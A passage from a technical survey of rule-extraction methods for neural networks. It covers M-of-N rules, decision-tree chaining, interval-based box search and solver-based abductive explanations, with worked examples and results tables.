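SUBSET first searches the positive links alone. In the example, B and C give a total of 4, which exceeds the threshold by 1. SUBSET then searches the negative links for sets large enough to cancel that surplus. The link from E, with a weight of −2, can cancel it, so the rule is "if B and C and not E, then on". When B, C and D are all true, the surplus is 3, which E cannot cancel, so the rule needs no negated antecedent. To keep the search short, SUBSET stops after finding a preset number of positive and negative sets, so it can miss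 valid rules.

### The M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's long lists often contained a simple pattern. When several links have the same weight, it doesn't matter which of them are active, only how many. A search can then consider groups of links instead of individual ones. Training rarely produces exactly equal weights, so their M-of-N method first makes them equal:

1. **Group the links.** Each link into a unit starts as its own group. The method repeatedly merges the two groups with the closest weights, and stops when no two groups are closer than 0.25.
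2. **Average the weights.** Every link in a group receives the group's average weight.
3. **Remove groups that don't matter.** The method removes a group if no possible combination of inputs lets it change whether the unit turns on. It also removes a group if switching it off never changes the unit's state on any training example.
4. **Adjust the biases.** Averaging and removal can change when a unit turns on. To compensate, the method retrains the biases while keeping the weights fixed, using a steep sigmoid with s of at least 5.
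5. **Write the rules.** Each unit becomes one rule, which compares a weighted count of true antecedents with a threshold.
6. **Simplify.** Where possible, the method replaces the weighted count with plain M-of-N rules. If this would take more than five rules, it leaves the weighted version.

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the method with a unit that has seven links. The first two steps group them into four links with weight 1.1 and three with weight 6.1. The four small links together contribute at most 4.4, so the total cannot exceed 10.5 when only one large link is active. Two large links alone give 12.2. If the threshold lies between 10.5 and 12.2, the small links never affect whether the unit activates, and the rule is that at least two of the three large links must be active.

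Simplification can produce several rules. In another of their examples, a unit turns on when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

Three combinations of conditions are enough: two from the first group (10.2), one from the first group and two from the second (12.1), or all three from the second (10.5). The corresponding rules are "2 of {B, C, D, E}", "1 of {B, C, D, E} and 2 of {X, Y, Z}", and "X and Y and Z".

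The method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas subset search takes exponential time. The tradeoff is that the rules from step 5 describe the altered network exactly but not the original, because steps 1 to 4 change the weights and biases.

### The comparison on DNA sequences

Towell and Shavlik compared the two methods on two tasks from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The data contained 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. The network had 228 inputs, one for each of the four possible nucleotides at each position. The second task was to recognise splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell uses to make a protein and the DNA that it cuts out. The network had to classify each sequence of 60 nucleotides as having one of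 two types of boundary at its centre, or neither. For this task, they drew 1,000 examples at random from 3,190.

Both networks started from rules in the biological literature, which performed poorly on their own. The promoter rules classified all 106 sequences as non-promoters, so they were right half the time, and the splice-junction rules were right 61% of the time. Towell and Shavlik split the examples into ten parts and trained on nine and tested on the tenth, until each part had been the test set. They repeated this procedure ten times.

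| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of SUBSET's rules on the training examples | 87% | 86% |
| Fidelity of the M-of-N rules on the training examples | 99% | 93% |
| Rules from SUBSET | 322 | 364 |
| Antecedents in SUBSET's rules | 1,582 | 1,072 |

On new promoter sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than both SUBSET's rules and the rules from three programs that learn without a network. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules, the network and two of those programs did not differ significantly in accuracy, while SUBSET's rules were much less accurate. The third program could not handle the task.

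The M-of-N rule sets were also far smaller. They contained fewer rules than the biologists' original sets and about as many antecedents. These counts slightly understate the size of the final sets because Towell and Shavlik took them before step 6, which can turn one rule into several. The final set they print for one promoter network has nine rules, five of which are still weighted sums. The rules do reveal something about the task, however, because they show that the network had learned to ignore the biologists' rules about the twist of the DNA helix.

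The comparison is not entirely fair to subset search. Towell and Shavlik call their SUBSET program a "straw man", and they set its limits so that it would find about 300 rules per task. They say that matching the network more closely would have required many more. The fidelity figures also come from the networks' training examples, so they may be higher than they would be on new sequences.

The M-of-N rules agreed with the network on only 10% of the promoter examples that it got wrong. Because there are only two classes, the rules classified the other 90% correctly, which helps accuracy but lowers fidelity. Towell and Shavlik suggest that removing weak links also removes accidental patterns that the network picked up from its training examples.

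They found support for this in the MONK's problems, a set of artificial tasks about 432 imaginary figures with features such as head shape and jacket colour. In all but one of the cases they plotted, the M-of-N rules needed fewer training examples than the network to classify all 432 figures correctly. But all these networks started from an approximate set of rules, which Towell and Shavlik list as a requirement of the method. DNA tasks may also suit M-of-N rules unusually well, since a protein can bind to DNA when enough of several possible bonds form.

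### Matching weights to templates

The M-of-N method needs training examples and a round of retraining. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (1994), proposed a simpler way to find M-of-N rules, which uses only the weights. They code false and true inputs as −1 and 1. Each M-of-N rule then corresponds to an ideal pattern of weights, or template:

- The N listed inputs have weights of equal size p, negative for negated conditions, and all other inputs have weight 0.
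- The bias is (1 + N − 2M)p.

When exactly M conditions hold, the total is p and the unit is on, but when only M − 1 hold, the total is −p and the unit is off.

A unit with ten inputs could compute 393,660 different M-of-N rules, but Alexander and Mozer show that at most 30 templates are worth considering. For each N, only the N largest weights can give the closest match, and their signs determine which conditions to negate. The sign of the bias then excludes nearly half of the possible values of M. With twenty inputs, this reduces 46 billion rules to 110 templates. For each template, the best value of p is

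p = (Σ|wᵢ| + (1 + N − 2M)b) / (N + (1 + N − 2M)²)

where b is the unit's bias and the sum runs over the N largest weights. The method keeps the template whose weights and bias are closest to the unit's own.

Under this coding, the four-input unit has weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1. Of 216 possible M-of-N rules, six templates remain. The template for "3 of {B, C, D, not E}" has p = 1 and matches the unit perfectly.

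The closest template can still be the wrong rule. Consider a unit with weights 3 and 2 on inputs A and B and a bias of −0.5. It turns on exactly when A is true, since even with B false the total is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. The squared distance from the unit's weights and bias is 4.25 for the template "A" and 3.17 for the template "A and B". The method therefore chooses "A and B", which gives the wrong answer when A is true and B is false. Running the unit on its four possible inputs would reveal the mistake, but the method doesn't include this test.

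Alexander and Mozer do provide a warning sign, which is the squared distance as a percentage of the squared length of the unit's weight vector, including the bias. It is 24% here. In their tests on simple logic problems, where the extracted rules were always right, it averaged at most 2.2%.

On real data, the rules were about as accurate as the network on two tasks and less accurate on a third. Rules for predicting a US politician's party from voting records were right 95.9% of the time on new cases, compared with 95.7% for the network, and rules for diagnosing breast tumours scored 95.2% against the network's 95.8%. For promoters, the rules reached 87.6% and the network 94.2%. Alexander and Mozer cite 93–96% for Towell and Shavlik's rules on the same task, but their own method needs only a single rule, which requires five of 13 listed nucleotides to be present.

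### Building rules through hidden layers

Weight-based methods produce rules for single units, and getting rules about the inputs requires combining them. CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, does this with decision trees. The trees can split a hidden unit's activation at any value, so CRED does not assume that hidden units are either on or off. Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* explains the method using a network with one hidden layer.

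CRED runs the training examples through the network, records the activations of the hidden units, and grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from them. In Zilke's example, the tree contains the rule "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1". CRED then grows another tree for each hidden condition to predict from the inputs whether the condition holds. The tree for h₂ > 0.5 gives three rules:

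- if i₀ > 0.5, then h₂ > 0.5
- if i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = a, then h₂ > 0.5
- if i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = b, then h₂ > 0.5

The tree for h₁ ≤ 0.6 gives one rule, "if i₀ ≤ 0.4, then h₁ ≤ 0.6". Substituting these rules into the first rule produces three combinations. The first combination requires i₀ to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.4, so CRED deletes it. The final rules are "if i₀ ≤ 0.4 and i₁ = a, then class 1" and the same rule with i₁ = b.

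DeepRED (2016), which Zilke describes in the thesis, extends the procedure to several hidden layers. It writes rules for the output in terms of the last hidden layer, then rules for each condition on that layer in terms of the layer before, and so on back to the inputs. Hidden units that appear in none of the trees drop out automatically. DeepRED then merges all the intermediate rules, deleting contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

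The merging makes the number of rules explode. Suppose that the answer, and then each condition in every layer, takes three rules to describe, and that each rule has two conditions. A rule with two conditions then turns into 3² = 9 rules with four conditions each. One layer further back, each of those turns into 3⁴ = 81 rules. If nothing can be deleted, the totals are:

| Hidden layers | Rules about the inputs | Conditions per rule |
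|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 4 |
| 2 | 2,187 | 8 |
| 3 | 14,348,907 | 16 |

Deletions usually keep the actual number lower, but Zilke reports that DeepRED still could not process many networks with just two hidden layers because it created too many intermediate rules.

Errors also build up, since each tree only approximates the layer it describes. Trees that test one input at a time are a poor fit for some very simple units. For example, a single unit can compute whether one input is at least as large as another, but such a tree has to approximate the sloping boundary in steps. Zilke notes that in the worst case the tree needs a separate split for every training example.

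ECLAIRE (2021) replaces the chain of substitutions with a single one, however deep the hidden layer is. It fits rules that map each hidden layer's activations directly to the predicted class, then replaces the conditions on those activations with conditions on the inputs. Under the table's assumptions, this produces at most 27 rules per hidden layer, or 81 for a network with three hidden layers. However, the rules no longer show how one layer builds on another, and the trees must capture several steps of the network's computation at once.

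### Training networks to be easier to read

All these methods except Towell and Shavlik's start from an ordinary trained network. Towell and Shavlik started from experts' rules and trained a network whose units already had a readable form. They also planned a version that would group similar weights repeatedly during training instead of only at the end. Two papers from 2026 train networks with readable units in other ways, one by changing the activation functions and the other by restricting the weights.

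*Bern2Edge* replaces the usual activation function with a Bernstein polynomial, a curve whose shape the network learns separately for each unit. A unit of degree n computes

σ(t) = Σₖ cₖ · C(n, k) · tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is a binomial coefficient, the coefficients c₀ to cₙ determine the shape, and t is the unit's weighted sum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With coefficients 0, 1, 1 and 0, for example, the curve is 3t(1 − t), which rises until t = 0.5 and then falls. If the weighted sum runs from −2 to 6, the turning point is at 2. This suggests two conditions on the inputs, one for weighted sums between −2 and 2 and one for those between 2 and 6.

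In the first hidden layer, the weighted sum is a linear function of the inputs, so each of these conditions describes a sloping band in input space. *Bern2Edge* takes the edges of the bands from the curve's turning points and inflection points, plus an evenly spaced grid. It then searches from general to specific, starting with each band as a rule with one condition. If too few of the training examples in the band receive the same prediction, it adds bands from other units. At each step it keeps at most two extensions of a rule to limit the number of candidates. Finally, it selects rules that cover many new examples and conflict little with those already chosen.

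The following results are for a task with ten inputs, in which the network has to recognise gamma rays in telescope data. *Bern2Edge* took the figures for DeepRED and ECLAIRE from the ECLAIRE paper.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 ± 9,799 | 5.43 | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| ECLAIRE | 396 ± 75 | 3.82 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Bernstein network | 44 ± 4 | 1.86 | 84.4% | 91.8% |

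The number of rules DeepRED produces grows unpredictably, which the average does not show. Its five runs had a mean of 5,143 rules and a standard deviation of 9,799, which is possible only if one run produced more than 20,000 rules.

The Bernstein network needs a ninth as many rules as ECLAIRE, but its rules are harder to read. Each condition sets a lower and an upper limit on a weighted sum of up to three inputs, so it can contain up to five numbers. The whole set contains about 410 numbers, a little over a quarter of the roughly 1,500 thresholds in ECLAIRE's rules if each ECLAIRE condition tests a single input. The Bernstein rules also leave some inputs uncovered, which are classified by a small decision tree that isn't included in the count. On census data, the rules covered between 78% and 96% of the test cases, depending on the network and the settings.

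The larger drawback is that the rules come from a smaller Bernstein network, which *Bern2Edge* trains to imitate the original. The 91.8% appears to measure agreement with this imitation. Anyone explaining a network already in use would also need to know how closely the imitation matches it.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* restricts the weights to −1, 0 and 1 and the biases to whole numbers. The activation function leaves totals between 0 and 1 unchanged and cuts off anything outside that range. Some units then compute exactly the operations of Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can be partly true:

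- "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1).
- "x or y" has the value min(1, x + y).
- "not x" has the value 1 − x.

A unit with weights 1 and 1 computes "x and y" if its bias is −1 and "x or y" if its bias is 0. More generally, a unit with p positive and n negative weights is an "and" if its bias is 1 − p and an "or" if its bias is n. When every unit fits one of these patterns, a reader can write the network exactly as a formula.

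The unit that turns on for "3 of {B, C, D, not E}" is neither an "and" nor an "or". It would have weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1, whereas an "and" needs a bias of −2 and an "or" a bias of 1. The extraction method then tries to split the unit into a tree of two-input units that uses each input once. No such tree can compute a 3-of-4 rule, so the method can only approximate it. An exact formula exists, but it has to repeat some inputs.

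Forcing the weights to whole numbers is also difficult. The paper compares three training methods. The first adds shortcut links that carry a layer's input past it, so that the units where the two paths meet automatically have two weights of 1. It reached whole numbers in all ten trials on one data set and in none on another. The second computes the network's outputs with rounded weights but adjusts unrounded copies. The third penalises weights far from −1, 0 and 1. The second and third methods always ended with whole numbers, but the third gave the same answer for every input on five of the six data sets.

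The loss of accuracy is clearest on the MONK's problems. Alexander and Mozer had used the same problems with the same numbers of training and test cases, and both papers report averages over ten runs.

| Problem | Template rules from ordinary networks (1994) | Best training method for Łukasiewicz networks (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 | 100% | 60.0% |
| MONK-2 | 100% | 70.4% |
| MONK-3 | 97.2% | 71.4% |

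Answering "no" every time on MONK-2 would score 67.1%. The target rule there is that exactly two of six conditions hold. The template method expresses this as "at least 2 but not 3", while Łukasiewicz units cannot express it directly. MONK-1 needs only "and" and "or", so the low score on it probably reflects difficulty in training.

Across all the data sets, only one trial produced a formula that needed no approximation. It was on MONK-3, and the formula was "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each name stands for one particular value of that feature. The formula is right in 97.2% of cases. The paper attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise, but the noise in MONK-3 is in the training labels. The problem's definition accepts any figure whose body is not octagonal and whose jacket is not blue, and also any figure with a green jacket and a sword. The second part adds exactly 12 of the 432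 figures, or 2.8%, which suggests that the errors occur because the formula lacks that part.

The paper's most practical example is a formula for heart disease that uses five of 22 inputs and is right for 85.0% of the test patients. The third training method produced this formula, but the paper's results table lists that method's accuracy as 60.0%, with no variation across ten trials. The formula must therefore come from a different trial, and the paper does not explain the difference in accuracy. The formula also takes practice to read, because in Łukasiewicz logic, joining two half-true statements with "and" produces a completely false one.

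## How are regions of the input space searched for rules?

Thrun wanted a method for networks whose hidden units don't act as on/off switches or represent concepts a person could name, so his search treats the network as a whole. It generates boxes in the input space and tests each one with validity interval analysis. He described two ways of choosing the boxes, one for each direction of search.

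### Widening and splitting

Specific-to-general search collects proved boxes one at a time:

1. Pick a random input that no rule covers yet, called the seed, and run the network on it to find its class C.
2. Form a box that contains only the seed. The rule "if the input is in this box, then class C" is trivially true.
3. Move one side of the box outwards by a small step and test the larger box. If the test proves the rule, keep the larger box. Otherwise undo the step.
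4. When no side can move any further, add the rule to the set and return to step 1.

Thrun says only that the box grows "by small amounts", so moving one side at a time is one way to implement this.

General-to-specific search keeps a list of conjectures that it has not yet proved:

1. Start the list with "every input belongs to class C" and "no input belongs to class C".
2. Test a conjecture from the list. If the test proves it, move it to the finished rules and delete the opposite conjecture about the same box.
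3. If the test fails, delete the conjecture, split its box into smaller boxes that together fill it, and add a conjecture for each.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

Widening takes many tests per rule. A box with five inputs has ten sides, and if each side can move 20 steps, one rule takes about 200 tests. Splitting takes few tests per box but can create a huge number of boxes, because halving a box along each of its n inputs makes 2ⁿ smaller ones. A search can instead split along one input at a time, but a poor choice of input wastes the split.

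With true-or-false inputs, splitting always ends, at worst when each box contains a single input. With numerical inputs, it usually goes on forever because some boxes always straddle the boundary between the classes, so the user has to set a smallest box size. When splitting reaches that size, the list shows exactly which regions are still undecided. Widening can stop at any time, but the user can only estimate how much its rules miss. For example, if 59 new random inputs all fall inside the boxes, the rules cover at least 95% of the volume with 95% confidence.

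When a test fails to prove a true rule, the widening search stops early and keeps a box smaller than necessary. The splitting search tests the same region again in smaller pieces, where validity interval analysis is more likely to succeed.

Thrun mentions a third source of candidates, a decision tree trained on the same data as the network. The analysis can check which of the tree's boxes hold for the network.

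### The robot arm

Thrun tried specific-to-general search on a network of 13 units that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The network took the joint angles and calculated the position of the arm's tip and its angle to the table. A set of joint angles was safe if the tip stayed above the table and unsafe if the arm would hit the table.

Some of the rules were very general. One seed, with joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, led to the rule

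IF a₂ ≤ 90.5° AND a₃ ≤ 27.3° THEN safe

The search had removed eight of the ten limits, and the rule covered 17.1% of all possible joint settings by volume. As the search continued, however, each new rule contributed less:

| Rules | Average volume of one rule | Volume covered by all of them |
|---|---|---|
| first 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| first 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| first 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
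| first 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

The paper's text says that 11 rules are enough, on average, to cover more than half of the space, but its table shows only 47.8% coverage with 100 rules.

The table also shows how much the rules overlap. The volumes of the first ten add up to 98% of the space, but together they cover only 30.2%, so an average covered point lies in about three of them. With all 10,000 rules, an average covered point lies in about 40. The last 9,000 rules have an average volume of 0.24% of the space, but only about a hundredth of that lies outside the earlier rules.

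Thrun observed that seeds near the middle of a class gave more general rules than seeds near the boundary. Each seed must be a point that no rule covers yet, so later seeds lie closer and closer to the boundary.

### Why the last part takes so many boxes

An example shows why coverage grows slowly. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and assigns a point to the class when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.25. The points in the class form a triangle with corners at (0.25, 1), (1, 0.25) and (1, 1). The largest box inside this triangle, where both inputs are at least 0.625, covers half of its area.

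Two smaller triangles of the same shape remain. The largest box in each again covers half and leaves two triangles, and so on. After k rounds, the search has 2ᵏ − 1 boxes and has left 1/2ᵏ of the class uncovered:

| Rounds | Boxes | Share of the class left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 127 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Letting the boxes overlap doesn't improve the coverage. The best arrangement is a staircase of boxes that all share the corner (1, 1), and n of them leave 1/(n + 1) of the class uncovered. For 2ᵏ − 1 boxes, that is 1/2ᵏ, the same as without overlap. Overlapping boxes make simpler rules, because each needs only two conditions, such as "x₁ ≥ 0.4375 and x₂ ≥ 0.8125", while the separate box in the same place also needs an upper limit on x₁. With or without overlap, covering 99% of the class takes at least 99 boxes, while the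 single oblique rule x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.25 covers all of it.

Boxes fit worse as the number of inputs grows. When a flat, sloping boundary cuts off a corner of an n-input space, the largest box inside the corner covers n!/nⁿ of the corner's volume. This is 50% for two inputs, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten.

In the triangle example, the widened box also depends on the seed and the order of the steps. Suppose the search lowers the limits on x₁ and x₂ in equal small steps. From the seed (0.95, 0.95), it reaches the largest box. The seed (0.95, 0.35) is already close to the boundary, so the limits stop at 0.925 and 0.325, and the box covers only 18% of the class. If the search starts from (0.95, 0.95) but lowers the limit on x₁ as far as possible before lowering the limit on x₂, it ends with "x₁ ≥ 0.3 and x₂ ≥ 0.95", which covers 12%.

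Splitting boxes needs no seeds. With two inputs, the search can halve both sides of every undecided box in each round. After two rounds it has proved that three boxes belong to the class, after three rounds six, and after four rounds twelve. These boxes leave 1/3, 1/6 and 1/12 of the class uncovered, close to the best possible 1/4, 1/7 and 1/13 for the same numbers of boxes. Each further round halves the undecided volume but doubles the number of undecided boxes. That number grows roughly 16-fold per round with five inputs and more than 500,000-fold with twenty.

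Thrun doubted that every network has a compact and accurate set of rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description".

### Widening by gradient descent

*A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, 2003) replaced the small trial steps with gradient descent. Its method, interval inversion, works backwards from a chosen output. To find a rule for the second of three classes, it sets a target interval of [0.5, 1] for the second output and [0, 0.5] for the other two. It then starts from a seed in that class, treated as a box of zero width.

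At each step, the method passes the box's intervals forward through the network, measures the squared distance between the limits of the output intervals and those of their targets, and moves the sides of the box in the direction that reduces this error. For example, if the second output is 0.9 at the seed, its interval starts as [0.9, 0.9], and the error falls as the box grows and the interval widens towards its target, [0.5, 1]. If all the output intervals end up inside their targets, this proves the rule, because interval arithmetic never underestimates a range. The method then scans an evenly spaced grid for a point that no rule covers and uses it as the next seed.

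Gradient descent saves trial steps, but it can expand the wrong sides of the box fastest. For a single unit with weights 3 and 1, it moves the limit on the first input three times as fast as the limit on the second. Moving the first limit also uses up three times as much of the room before the boundary as moving the second limit the same distance, so the box would be larger if the second limit moved three times as fast as the first.

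Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report that one rule covered 86% of a network's output in one case, and that 64 rules covered 100% in others. These results come from the most favourable of the ten networks they trained for each data set. The averages are very different:

| Data set | Grid spacing | Average number of rules | Average coverage | Fewest rules for any network | Coverage of those rules |
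|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| balance scale | 0.2 | 331 | 74% | 323 | 75% |
| balance scale | 0.13 | 746 | 83% | 671 | 82% |
| liver disorders | 0.2 | 6,357 | 93% | 64 | 100% |
| liver disorders | 0.13 | 19,290 | 85% | 1 | 89% |
| MONK-1 | 0.2 | 8,900 | 81% | 5,036 | 82% |
| MONK-1 | 0.13 | 47,211 | 81% | 35,842 | 83% |
| MONK-2 | 0.2 | 7,288 | 93% | 64 | 100% |
| MONK-2 | 0.13 | 12,943 | 83% | 1 | 88% |

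Coverage here is the share of random points that fall inside the boxes, counting only points that turn on exactly one output. When a single box covers almost 90% of them, the network gives the same answer nearly everywhere, and there is little to extract. For MONK-1, a task with only 432 possible inputs, the method produced an average of 47,211 rules. A list of the network's answers to those inputs would be about a hundredth as long and would match the network exactly on them. The method produces so many rules because it treats the inputs as continuous and also describes the network's behaviour between the 432 points.

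The grid limits the method to networks with few inputs. A spacing of 0.2 gives six grid points per input, counting both ends, which makes 46,656 points for six inputs and about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ for twenty.

### Dropping conditions with a solver

Since about 2019, researchers have revived specific-to-general search, using exact solvers to test candidate rules. They usually explain one decision at a time, starting from a complete description of the input and removing every condition that the decision doesn't depend on. The result is called an abductive explanation. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines it as a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the network's answer, whatever values the other features take within their ranges. An example is the rule "if x₁ = 3 and x₄ = 7, then class C".

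Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give the standard procedure:

1. Start with all n values of the input as conditions.
2. Leave out one condition and ask a solver whether any input that satisfies the others gets a different answer.
3. If the solver proves that there is none, drop the condition for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Do the same for each of the other conditions.

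This is the widening procedure with only two possible widths for each side of the box, a single value or the full range. It takes one solver call per input. A single pass is enough because dropping conditions only makes the rule broader, so a condition that the search could not drop earlier still cannot be dropped later. The Anchors method builds similar rules but tests them on samples, so it cannot guarantee that they hold.

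The result is minimal, meaning that no remaining condition can be dropped, but it depends on the order in which the search tries to drop them. For the unit with the rule "3 of {B, C, D, not E}" and an input that meets all four conditions, the search drops the first condition it tries and must keep the other three, so the order determines which of four possible explanations the user sees.

The order in which inputs are tried can also change the rule's length. Suppose a unit turns on when 2A + B + C exceeds 1.5, and all three inputs are true. If the search tries removing A first, it succeeds and ends with "B and C". If it starts with B or C, it ends with "A". *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with three numerical inputs. It also points out that choosing a good order is circular, because the unimportant inputs should be tried first, but the explanation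 is meant to identify which inputs are unimportant.

Finding the shortest explanation is harder than finding one that merely cannot be shortened. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the shortest is Σ₂ᴾ-hard for networks in general. Roughly, this means that even if every solver call were instant, no known method could do it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs.

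### From exact values to intervals

An abductive explanation is often too narrow to be useful when the inputs are numbers. For example, a rule that applies only when a patient's height is exactly 1.825 m covers almost nobody. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) therefore widen each value left in the explanation to an interval, or to a set if the input is a category such as colour.

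They illustrate the method with a formula for student grades. A student has marks from 0 to 10 for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R), and the final score is

S = max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H, R)

The grade is B if S is at least 7 but less than 9, and A if S is at least 9. One student has Q = 5, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 8, which gives a score of 8 and a B. The search tries to drop the conditions in that order:

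- Q has to stay, because a quiz mark of 10 would raise the score to 9.5 and the grade to A.
- X can go. With Q = 5 and H = 5 the weighted sum is at most 8, and R = 8 keeps the score from falling below 8.
- H can go, since the weighted sum is then at most 8.5.
- R has to stay, because a project mark of 10 would earn an A.

The explanation is "if Q = 5 and R = 8, then B". The second stage moves the limits in steps of 0.2. With X and H free to rise to 10, the weighted sum can reach 0.3Q + 7, so Q can rise to 6.6 before an A becomes possible. Q can also fall to 0, because the project alone is enough for a B. R can range from 7 to 8.8. The final rule is

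IF Q ≤ 6.6 AND 7 ≤ R ≤ 8.8 THEN grade B

Izza and colleagues remark that a different order would have produced a different explanation before the widening, but this is not true in this example. Raising either Q or R to 10 while everything else stays the same earns an A, so both conditions are needed whatever the order, and together they are sufficient.

Their experiments used random forests, large collections of decision trees. Trees compare each input with a limited number of thresholds, which limits the number of intervals a search has to try. A neural network has no such list of thresholds, so the search needs a step size. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, used the solver Marabou to carry out the widening on a network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units that predicted the risk of a heart attack. The table gives averages per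 patient.

| Type of explanation | Inputs no longer fixed at one value | Conditions | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| widened to intervals | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| linear inequalities | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

Widening tripled the number of solver calls, but on average nearly three inputs per patient stayed fixed at exact values. A box that fixes even one numerical input has no volume. Labbaf and colleagues strictly limited the number of widening attempts, so a longer search might have done better.

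The last row comes from a different technique, Craig interpolation, which produces oblique rules. The solver receives two statements, "the input is this patient's record" and "the network puts the input in the other class", and proves that they contradict each other. An algorithm then uses the proof to derive a third statement, which involves only the network's inputs, follows from the first statement and contradicts the second. This statement is a verified rule that covers the patient. In the triangle example, the broadest such statement for the seed (0.95, 0.95) is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.25, which describes the whole class.

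For real networks the rules are much longer, and nobody can take in 51 inequalities over 13 inputs at once. Removing the redundant ones reduced the average to 6.4 but took about 8 seconds per patient. For a network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits, the rules had 209 inequalities, and trying to shorten them for 50 images exceeded the two-hour limit. Interpolation also slowed down more than deleting conditions did when Labbaf and colleagues added hidden layers. They suspect this is because their solver, unlike Marabou, has no special techniques for neural networks.

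### How large the networks can be

Making one solver call per input is slow for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Bassan and colleagues speed up each call by testing a smaller network. They merge hidden units that behave alike and keep track of the largest error this can cause, so that any explanation proved for the small network also holds for the original. If the small network is too crude for them to drop many conditions, they enlarge it step by step.

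Boumazouza and colleagues reduce the number of calls with FAME, a program that can drop many conditions at once. Conditions that pass separate tests can't always be dropped together. In the four-input unit, any one of the four conditions can be dropped if the other three stay, but no two can be dropped together. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how much each input, if free to vary, could help each rival class. It can drop a group of conditions when, for every rival class, the sum of these limits stays within the network's margin over that class.

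In one of their examples, the margins are 10 over class 1 and 20 over class 2, and there are three conditions to consider:

| Condition | Most it could help class 1 | Most it could help class 2 | Larger share of a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| second | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| third | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME starts with the third condition because it uses the smallest share of a margin. It then adds the first, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Adding the second would bring the total for class 1 to 12, which exceeds 10, so FAME keeps that condition. After each round, FAME recalculates the limits, which tend to be tighter because fewer inputs remain undecided. VERIX+, a solver-based program, can then remove any conditions that are still unnecessary.

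The table compares VERIX+ alone with the combination of the two programs:

| Network | Inputs | Conditions kept by VERIX+ | Time | Conditions kept by the combination | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, two hidden layers of 10 units | 784 | 280 | 14 s | 224 | 14 s |
| digits, convolutional | 784 | 160 | 57 s | 114 | 34 s |
| traffic signs, two hidden layers of 10 units | 3,072 | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 9 s |
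| traffic signs, convolutional | 3,072 | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but its explanations for the third network are larger. They also say the method scales to large networks, but although the images they use are fairly large, the networks are tiny by current standards. The largest is a compact residual network, which has shortcut links between layers and classifies small colour photographs. They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* acknowledges that solvers still cannot handle state-of-the-art networks.

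Like the image problems in the verification competition, these explanations cover only near-copies of one picture. The pixels outside the explanation can change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. In the heart-attack network, by contrast, the inputs outside the explanation can take any value in their range.

### Listing every linear region

Some networks are small enough to describe completely. A ReLU network computes a single linear function in each region of the input space where the same units are on. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) lists these regions and turns them into rules.

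They require every input to be a category, such as a colour or a size, and sort numerical inputs into a few ranges first. Their method moves forward through the network:

1. For each unit in the first hidden layer, find the combinations of categories that determine whether the unit is on. Record each combination as a rule, together with the linear function that the unit computes there, which is zero if the unit is off.
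2. For each unit in the next layer, combine the rules of the units that feed into it. In every combination, the unit's weighted sum is again a linear function of the inputs.
3. If the sign of this sum is still open, add further categories to the rule until it is settled.
4. Continue to the output, and keep the rules for which the output is positive.

Lal and Mithal demonstrate this with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. Its two hidden units are

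n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

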